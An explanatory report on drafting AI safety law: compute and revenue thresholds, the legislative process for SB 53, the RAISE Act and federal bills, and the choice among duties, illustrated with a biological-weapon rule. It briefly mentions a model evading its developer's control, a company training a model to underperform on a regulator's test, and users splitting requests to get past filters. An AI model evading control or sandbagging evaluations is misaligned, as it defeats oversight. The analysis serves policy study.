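# Writing AI safety law: how legislatures set technical requirements, and how competing interests shape the text

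## How a safety goal becomes a legal requirement

AI safety law consists of statutes and rules that require developers of the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted the first American state law aimed at the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since followed. Members of the US Congress have written several bills, but none has become law. These laws and bills differ a good deal, but they respond to overlapping worries that a very capable model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a large cyberattack with little human direction, or escape its developer's control.

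A rule that "a model must not help someone build a biological weapon" would probably pass most legislatures unopposed, but it would hardly work as a legal requirement. A microbiology textbook helps slightly, and so does a chatbot that explains to a student how to grow bacteria. Companies could not tell how much help is too much, and courts could not tell which company to hold responsible. To make the rule enforceable, drafters have to decide whom it covers, what they must do, how to test whether they have done it, who writes the detail, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

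### Drafting the biological-weapon rule

The word "model" covers everything from spam filters to the systems behind ChatGPT, and few people want to regulate all of them. Legislatures have therefore focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so most drafters use a stand-in, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. This figure is a total, but its usual abbreviation, FLOP, is easily confused with operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten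 thousand such chips would take just under four months. The legislature knew the threshold was provisional. It acknowledged in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the drafter must also decide who has to comply. The party best placed to prevent harm could be the company that trained the model, the business that built an app on it, or the cloud provider that rented out the chips. SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, would have put duties on developers, compute providers and auditors. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act put them on developers alone, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European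 and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The state laws use the concept of catastrophic risk to define how severe the harm must be. In SB 53, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people (wording that appears in the California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill) or to more than $1 billion in damage. The enacted text also requires that the harm come from a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds are expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human involvement, and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. Expert help from a model in poisoning three people would therefore fall outside the definition, because too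 few people would be harmed. The EU's concept is wider and, according to CSIS, includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

The duty can take several forms. A legislature can ban a result, as New York's did in the version of the RAISE Act that it first passed, which prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It can require precautions and leave a court to judge whether they were good enough. Or it can require the developer to publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. (State bills also call this a "safety and security protocol" or a "frontier AI framework".) The choice determines what counts as a violation. A company violates a ban by releasing a dangerous model, but it violates a disclosure law if the document is missing or false, or if the company departs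 from it.

If the drafter chooses to ban "expert-level assistance", somebody has to turn the phrase into a measurement. An evaluator could ask the model a few hundred virology questions and compare its score with that of specialists. Or the evaluator could recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and see which group gets further with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work. A model might pass one test and fail the other. For either test, somebody also has to set a pass mark and decide whether to test the model with its safeguards switched on.

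The legislature could write all of that into the statute, but it would then have to pass a new law whenever the science changes. It could also leave the task to an agency, a standards body or the companies. The three federal proposals now before Congress differ on this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act would make models meet safety standards set by the government, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The bills also differ on who does the checking. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas FRONTIER relies on independent organisations. For enforcement, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, while other drafters would let an official block a release or let victims sue.

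With every blank filled in, the goal might read as follows:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer must have an independent evaluator use a method the agency publishes to test whether the model gives people without laboratory training expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The developer must not release a model that fails. The Attorney General may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

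This clause is invented, and California's law has nothing like it. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest on CalMatters. In principle, a developer with a weak framework could comply fully and still release a model that helps with a weapon. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen allies instead ask Congress to have the government, not the companies, set mandatory safety standards. The two camps mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether anyone outside the companies yet knows enough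 to set those standards, and about the consequences of waiting until someone does.

### The layers of law

The rules for a regulated industry are spread over several layers, and the statute contains little of the working detail. In the biological-weapon case, a statute might forbid the release of models that give expert-level help. An agency rule might list the accepted tests. A technical standard might specify how to run one of them, including the number of participants, and a company's policy might name the manager who can halt a launch. Each layer is easier to change than the one above it, and each is binding for a different reason.

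A statute binds because a legislature passed it, and courts will enforce it unless it conflicts with a constitution or, for an American state, with federal law. A state statute can also have practical effects beyond the state's borders. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three state laws together form a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

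Agency rules bind a company as a statute does, but only within the limits of the power the statute grants. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department issued a rule on a subject outside that authority, a developer could ask a court to strike it down. Guidance that an agency publishes without using its rulemaking power generally does not bind companies, though they tend to read it closely.

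A technical standard starts out as advice and gains legal force when a statute or rule requires companies to follow it or rewards them for doing so. Under EU law, for example, a company that follows certain standards is presumed to comply. SB 53 gives standards a much weaker role, requiring a large developer only to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards into its framework.

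A developer can usually drop a safety promise in its company policy whenever it likes, unless a statute backs the promise. SB 53 changes this by requiring developers to "implement" their own policies, which lets the state enforce what they wrote. As a result, rival companies can have quite different obligations, because each writes its own. A company that promises more also takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

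An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can compel a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Ten days later the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That directive was binding because it rested on export-control law. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. Even if that overstates the case, a company deciding how to respond to a "voluntary" request will want to know which statutes the government could use if the company declined. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter*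 (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, concludes that a predictable review process "requires a statutory framework".

### From bill to law

American lawmakers sometimes circulate a discussion draft before introducing a bill. LawAI, a legal research group, describes this as a text meant to start a conversation and collect reactions. According to the announcement on Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act began as part of one such draft, the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors reworked over seven weeks of feedback.

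Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, a smaller group of legislators who specialise in the subject. They hear from interested parties, amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Much of the detailed bargaining happens at this stage, often quickly. When SB 53 reached a California Assembly committee in 2025, the committee's staff listed TechNet, a technology trade group, as opposing the bill unless it was amended. The staff also warned that some groups might not have caught up with amendments published only the week before.

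A bill that survives committee needs a vote of the full chamber (a floor vote), and then has to pass the other chamber in identical words. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill returned to the Senate, which agreed to the changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

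The governor could have vetoed the bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with two-thirds of each chamber, but they seldom get enough votes.

The main obstacle in Congress has been getting a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

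New York has an extra stage. Its governor often agrees to sign a bill only if lawmakers promptly pass a second bill with agreed changes to the first, called chapter amendments. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes the practice as an alternative to the veto, and the threat of a veto gives the governor leverage. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act as drafted "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Polk reports that she approved it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so descriptions of the act from 2025 may well cover clauses that no longer exist.

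The European Union reaches its final text through a three-way negotiation, or "trilogue". The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, each settle on their own version. Negotiators for both then meet with the Commission, mostly in private, to agree on one text that Parliament and the Council must each approve. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. ChatGPT was released during that time, and the negotiators had to fit rules for general-purpose models into a law that the Commission had not designed for them.

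### The laws and bills as of December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the law's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028.

The federal texts are at different stages. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the original bill, with three sponsors from each party, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, in a release that Targeted News Service carried, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. According to Targeted News Service, the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced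 the MONITOR Act the next day.

| Law or bill | Key date | Status | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Dead: the governor vetoed it | Safety protocols, yearly outside audits and a shutdown capability |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In force since August 2024; duties phase in by stages | A broad AI law that includes risk duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
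| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 (signature) | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Public safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 (signature); 27 March 2026 (amendments) | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with rulemaking by a state agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 (signature) | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Close to SB 53, plus compulsory outside audits |
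| Federal FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 (referral to committee) | Original bill in House committee; revision published in November | Safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports to a new Commerce Department office |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | 2 December 2026 (draft text) | Discussion draft; no one has introduced it | Government testing against government standards, with power to block a release |
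| Federal MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 (announcement) | New Senate bill | A licence before any advanced model's release |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Unless Congress votes unusually fast in December, the sponsors of all three federal texts will have to reintroduce their proposals in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the committees.

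## Which companies and models the law covers

Any sponsor who reintroduces a federal bill in January will have to specify who it covers. Legislators usually use training compute as a proxy for capability, but they have also based coverage on training cost and the developer's revenue or research spending. The EU also lets a regulator designate individual models.

### Training compute

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties for models with "systemic risk".

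A developer can estimate the count before training begins, with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor of six is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

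Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This figure is 4% below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and almost ten times the EU threshold. The model would be subject to systemic-risk duties under EU law but, on this figure alone, would fall outside SB 53. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the California threshold.

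The formula describes one long training run, but developers now do a lot more training after that run ends. They fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. SB 53 counts the operations used in all of this training toward the total. The model in the example would need only 4 × 10^24 more operations to reach the threshold, so any sizable reinforcement-learning stage would probably make it a frontier model.

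Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. The student's own compute count stays low because most of the compute went into training the larger model. SB 53 counts the compute for modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch is not obviously a modification of the larger model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the amended act has no such clause and takes its definition of a frontier model from California.

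The count also excludes the computing power used to run the finished model. A model that reasons for an hour, or works in a hundred parallel copies, can solve problems that it would get wrong in a quick reply. If two companies released identical models, the one whose customers could afford to run theirs for longer would in practice be offering something more capable. The count also leaves out failed experiments and the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 counts low-precision and high-precision operations the same, although chips perform low-precision ones faster.

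Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny through tests and risk assessments. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. This seems the right way to use compute, because it provides an early, rough measure of how much effort went into a model but is a poor basis for deciding whether the model is dangerous.

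### Training cost, revenue and research spending

California's failed SB 1047 used both compute and cost to define which models it covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of one version, training a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would assess the cost itself, using prices at the start of training. The bill also covered a modified version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

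The cost test kept small companies out, but it also meant that a model could drop out of the law because chips had become cheaper to rent, even if it was no less capable. The 3,200 years that a single chip would need for 10^26 operations come to about 28 million chip-hours. At $4 an hour, the run costs about $111 million and the bill covers the model, but at $3 an hour it costs about $83 million and the bill does not cover it.

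SB 53 uses a developer's revenue instead of cost. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. Revenue determines how much a developer has to do but doesn't affect whether its model counts as a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large one must write a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, according to Gluck, so the law has little means of enforcing a smaller company's duties.

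Revenue is easy to audit, and a company knows the figure before the year begins, but it only measures sales. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would fall below a revenue threshold, while a supermarket chain that owned a modest AI laboratory would be far above it.

Research spending is closer to what legislators care about. California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026, would restrict how the biggest developers use computing power for research. It covers companies that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months, counting computing power and staff pay, and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. These details come from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker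 Protection Act*, uses a longer list of measures of company size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 employees in AI work. The valuation test would make coverage hard to predict, because a company's valuation can double in a month without any new training.

### How a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many different AI tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

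C / 6^t

If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months. The American threshold of 10^26 dates from October 2023, and three years at this rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 216.

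The real decline is less smooth than the formula implies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A technique that saves a leading laboratory three quarters of its computing power might save a university group almost nothing, so small developers may catch up more slowly than the formula predicts.

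Meanwhile, spending on training has grown, which pushes more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it would exempt even more of the efficient models. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and miss important ones in the same year.

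The second problem has already occurred. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he can see the company's records.

SB 53 probably would not cover these models, even though its total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure already includes those later stages. A model whose full total stays under 10^26 is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. The result could differ for a model that Anthropic made by continuing to train an older one. SB 53 counts the original run as well as all later training, so if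 Anthropic's total left out the older model's training, the legal total would be higher.

Anthropic would remain covered as a company if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the disclosure doesn't rule out that the company's Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. But SB 53's main duties apply to each frontier model. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the safety framework covers the developer's "frontier models", a transparency report is due when the developer deploys a new one, and incident reports also concern frontier models. Anthropic could therefore be a large frontier developer and still owe California no transparency report for most of what it released this year. It publishes such reports voluntarily, but a less careful company could choose not to.

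Outsiders would have struggled to work any of this out. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* put the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above any current training run. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models near 10^27. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure reworked the estimate around a figure four times smaller. These informed estimates span at least two orders of magnitude, so a regulator that wants to enforce a compute threshold will need access to the developers' own records.

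### Regulating the company instead of the model

Before Anthropic's disclosure, policy writer Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggested that the law select companies, for instance by their spending on AI research, and regulate their conduct.

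Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, because so much now depends on later training and on reasoning while the model runs. They also argue that danger can come from how a company operates. A developer can guard its model weights badly, give an unreleased model too much freedom inside its own network, or ignore a warning from its staff. These failures aren't tied to one particular model, and some can happen before the company releases anything. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole bank rather than waiting for a particular loan to reach a certain size.

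Anthropic's figures strengthen this argument considerably. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would presumably cover Anthropic and therefore every Claude model, however efficiently the company trained it, so nobody would have to decide whether distillation counts as a modification.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, found general thresholds based on the developer mostly undesirable in the current AI landscape and preferred training compute combined with other measures. Company-based rules could miss a small company with a dangerous model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost under $3 million in two years, even with no fall in chip prices. Defenders of company-based rules can reply that a big spender will almost certainly reach each dangerous capability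 first, which gives the legislature some time to widen the law. That addresses a capability's first appearance much better than its later spread, and a year or two is not long for a legislature.

Companies may also try to avoid a law by reorganizing. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. Lifland and colleagues worry that under SB 27, independent start-ups could do research with a large developer's models without being subject to the limits, and that the developer would then get the results. They also note that the bill counts only research spending connected with models above 10^25 operations. A company could lower its official spending by moving work to smaller models, so even a company-based test can have the weaknesses of a compute threshold if it relies on one.

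In November 2026 California published recommendations that would widen coverage further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards would cover efficient small developers that fall below the thresholds, but unless they are very light, they would also bring back the burden on small companies that the thresholds were meant to avoid.

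### Staying just below the line

Brookings reports a concern that companies could avoid SB 53's requirements by stopping just short of 10^26 operations or organising their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. Staying under the compute threshold would be easy for a developer close to it. The developer in the earlier example could cut its training text by a few percent and hardly notice the difference in the model. But few companies would turn away revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework, and most of the large developers already publish one.

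A company's incentive to avoid coverage depends on what the law requires. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so a company has little reason to distort its research to avoid it. SB 27 would restrict the research itself, which would give companies a strong reason to do so. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model under 10^25 operations can probably already outperform the older, larger models that the bill would still let companies use for research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

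A lower compute threshold makes the law harder to avoid but covers more companies. Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. On the same assumptions as before, at $4 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $11 million. A fairly small company could raise that much, so the objection has some merit against a law that uses only a compute test. It is much weaker against SB 27, which applies only to companies that also spend at least $1 billion on research.

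SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change, but it mostly does not cover the people who download those models. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a covered model ends up with a frontier model under the statute, because the computing power used in the original training run still counts. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power on the model, and the start-up has used very little. This spares thousands of small businesses that the law was not aimed at. It may also mean that nobody has to report on the modified version, even if the changes removed its safeguards. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which would have covered only very large modifications. New York exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, but California's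 law has no such exception.

### Designation, and who may move the line

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law can still cover efficient models. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

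Designation works well for efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. However, a company cannot know before training whether the regulator will designate its model, and it can contest each decision. Much of the coverage still comes from the automatic threshold. A Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would be covered in Europe without being designated, but SB 53 would not cover it.

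The power to change the numbers varies as well:

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | None | A state agency, every year, with a board's approval |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | None | The European Commission |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | More than $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
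| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Same as SB 53 | The legislature, with agency rules on implementation |

California's SB 1047 would have given the most power to an agency. In one version, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute threshold starting in 2027. A later version gave this job to the Government Operations Agency. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators replaced this power with reports to the Legislature, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

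The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Its page for public comments lists the conflicting criteria it must weigh. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Revenue does well on all three but is a weak indicator of danger. A capability test would be a much better indicator, but nobody can run it before training. Compute gives an early answer, but this year's evidence suggests that outsiders cannot check it.

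Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. To tell whether the law applied, a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest run, which companies usually keep secret. One enormous run by a single company could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every other company. And the threshold would miss a model that matches the leading ones with a fiftieth of their computing power. California would need a different test to cover such a model. The Department of Technology can only recommend one, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

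## How exactly the duty is worded

After deciding which companies a law covers, its drafters have to decide what those companies must do. They can write a bright-line rule, such as a number or a deadline, so that everyone knows in advance what is required, or they can write an open-ended duty, such as "reasonable care", and let a court or regulator decide case by case what it requires. They also have to choose whether the duty applies to the product's design, to the results, or to how the company manages its risks.

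### The price of precision

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between a bright-line rule and an open-ended duty largely as a question of cost. (Lawyers usually call an open-ended duty a "standard", which is unrelated to a technical standard.) A bright-line rule typically costs more to write, because someone has to find the right answer before anyone can comply. An open-ended duty costs more to apply, because each company has to pay for advice on what the words require, and a judge has to work it out again if there is a dispute.

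The better choice therefore depends on how often people will apply the law. Let W be the cost of writing it, A the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times people apply it. The bright-line rule is cheaper overall when

W_rule + n × A_rule < W_open + n × A_open

which is the same as

n > (W_rule − W_open) / (A_open − A_rule)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise limit on help with biological weapons costs $12 million to write, mostly for studies and expert panels, while a "reasonable care" clause costs $1 million. Each release decision costs $50,000 in legal and expert work under the limit and $600,000 under the clause. The limit costs $11 million more to write but saves $550,000 per decision, so it pays for itself after 20 decisions. A speed limit pays for itself almost immediately because thousands of drivers apply it.

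Kaplow concludes that when people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to match it than to match a duty that gets its content after they have acted. A company that can check a number in an afternoon will probably do so. If finding out what "reasonable" means takes a six-figure legal bill, the company may guess instead, possibly in its own favour.

Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A bright-line rule can run to 200 pages of test protocol with exceptions, while a judge applying "reasonable care" may look at only two or three facts. Critics often call bright-line rules crude because a single score limit might block a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. If a rule is crude, the drafter could add detail to it instead of giving up on rules.

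### Few companies, fast change and irreversible harm

This calculation is different for frontier AI than for road traffic, partly because only a few companies train frontier models. If five developers each make two release decisions a year, the hypothetical limit above takes two years to pay for itself. If the test behind it goes out of date after one year, the limit never pays for itself, because it has cost $12.5 million by then, compared with $7 million for the open-ended clause, and replacing it costs more.

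Having few companies and fast change both favour open-ended duties, at least on legal costs. But having few companies also weakens such duties, because courts clarify them case by case. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have ruled on a vast number of crashes. Five AI developers will produce far fewer cases, so "reasonable care" could stay vague for a long time.

Irreversible harm changes the comparison much more. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and one wording lowers its probability by one in a thousand for each release. That wording prevents an expected $10 million in losses per release, which is more than the $5.5 million gap in the example's first-year costs. These numbers are again invented, but with stakes this high, the legal bills matter far less than which wording prevents more harm.

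Courts usually decide what an open-ended duty requires, but they normally rule after something has gone wrong. With frontier models, the first important case might follow the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent. This is a good reason to settle what the duty requires before a model is released, but the legislature doesn't have to do that by writing a number into the statute. A poorly chosen number could do harm, because a company that has passed the official test may stop looking for dangers. A regulator could instead apply an open-ended duty to each model before its release. This is probably affordable for frontier models, which would require only about ten decisions a year, though it would be far too expensive for cars on a road.

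### Design, outcome or process

The other drafting choice concerns the part of a company's work that the duty attaches to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and producing outputs, and they match a type of regulation to each stage. A design rule prescribes the equipment or method a company must use. An outcome rule limits the result and leaves the method to the company. A process rule makes the company study its own risks and plan how to control them. (Coglianese and Lazer call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.)

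A meat-processing plant could face design, outcome and process rules. A design rule might specify the refrigerator, and an outcome rule might limit the amount of Salmonella in the finished meat. Under the process rule that the US Department of Agriculture adopted in 1996, the plant lists the hazards at each step and finds the points where it can control them. It then sets its own limit for each point, monitors whether it stays within those limits, and records what it did when it didn't.

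The department had a practical reason for this. Its inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can detect them, but some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

Coglianese and Lazer generalise from cases like this. An outcome rule is workable if the government can measure the outcome at a reasonable cost. A design rule is workable if the companies are similar and their technology is stable, because one good method will then suit everyone for years. A process rule makes most sense when neither condition is met.

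Frontier AI mostly fits that last description. The outcome legislators care about is a catastrophe, which nobody can sensibly measure by counting, and test scores are only a proxy for it. Developers resemble one another more than food companies do, but their technology changes so quickly that a prescribed method would soon be out of date. This helps explain why legislatures keep choosing safety frameworks, which are a process rule.

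A process rule can require a company to plan, to follow its plan, or both. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires only planning. Companies must look for ways to use fewer toxic substances, but they don't have to carry out what they find, and the public cannot see the plans. Still, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported that they had carried out at least some of the projects. Using fewer chemicals often saves money, so for many companies a requirement to look was enough. AI developers have less reason to act on their own findings, which might call for delaying a profitable product. A planning duty alone would probably achieve much less with them.

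### Four versions of the biological-weapon rule

The goal that a model must not help someone build a biological weapon could become any of these clauses, all of them invented:

- **Reasonable care:** A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its model from materially helping anyone to make a biological weapon.
- **A test limit:** A developer must not release a model if novices who use it complete over 20% more of the agency's laboratory exercise than novices who use only a search engine.
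- **A required safeguard:** A developer must run a program that screens every request and reply for biological-weapon content and blocks whatever it flags.
- **Publish a plan and follow it:** A developer must publish a plan for assessing and limiting the risk that its model helps someone to make a biological weapon, and must comply with that plan.

Under the reasonable-care clause, a company could release a model that had given novices substantial help with making a weapon in the company's own tests, provided it had added good filters and kept careful records of its reasoning. If someone later got past the filters and made a weapon, a court might still find that the company's precautions had been reasonable. The company would probably cite its competitors' practices in its defense. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but they may hesitate when the only experts work in that industry.

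A company subject to the test limit could release a model that scored 19%. It could also train the model to do badly on the agency's exercise while leaving its knowledge of other pathogens intact. If the company's own biologists suspected a danger that the exercise didn't cover, they would have no legal argument for delay under this clause. These problems would exist even if the exercise measured real-world help, which is difficult to do.

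The safeguard clause would allow a company to install a screening program that caught only the most blatant requests. A user could get past it by splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones. The drafter could require a minimum accuracy, but that would turn part of the clause into a test limit. The clause also works badly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the screen. It would either ban open-weight releases or exempt them, depending on how strictly it is read.

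Safeguards required by law can also become outdated. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that developers long relied on human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A statute prescribing the older method would have forced companies to keep using it. Schuett and colleagues propose that standards bodies instead set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to users' attempts to bypass the safeguards.

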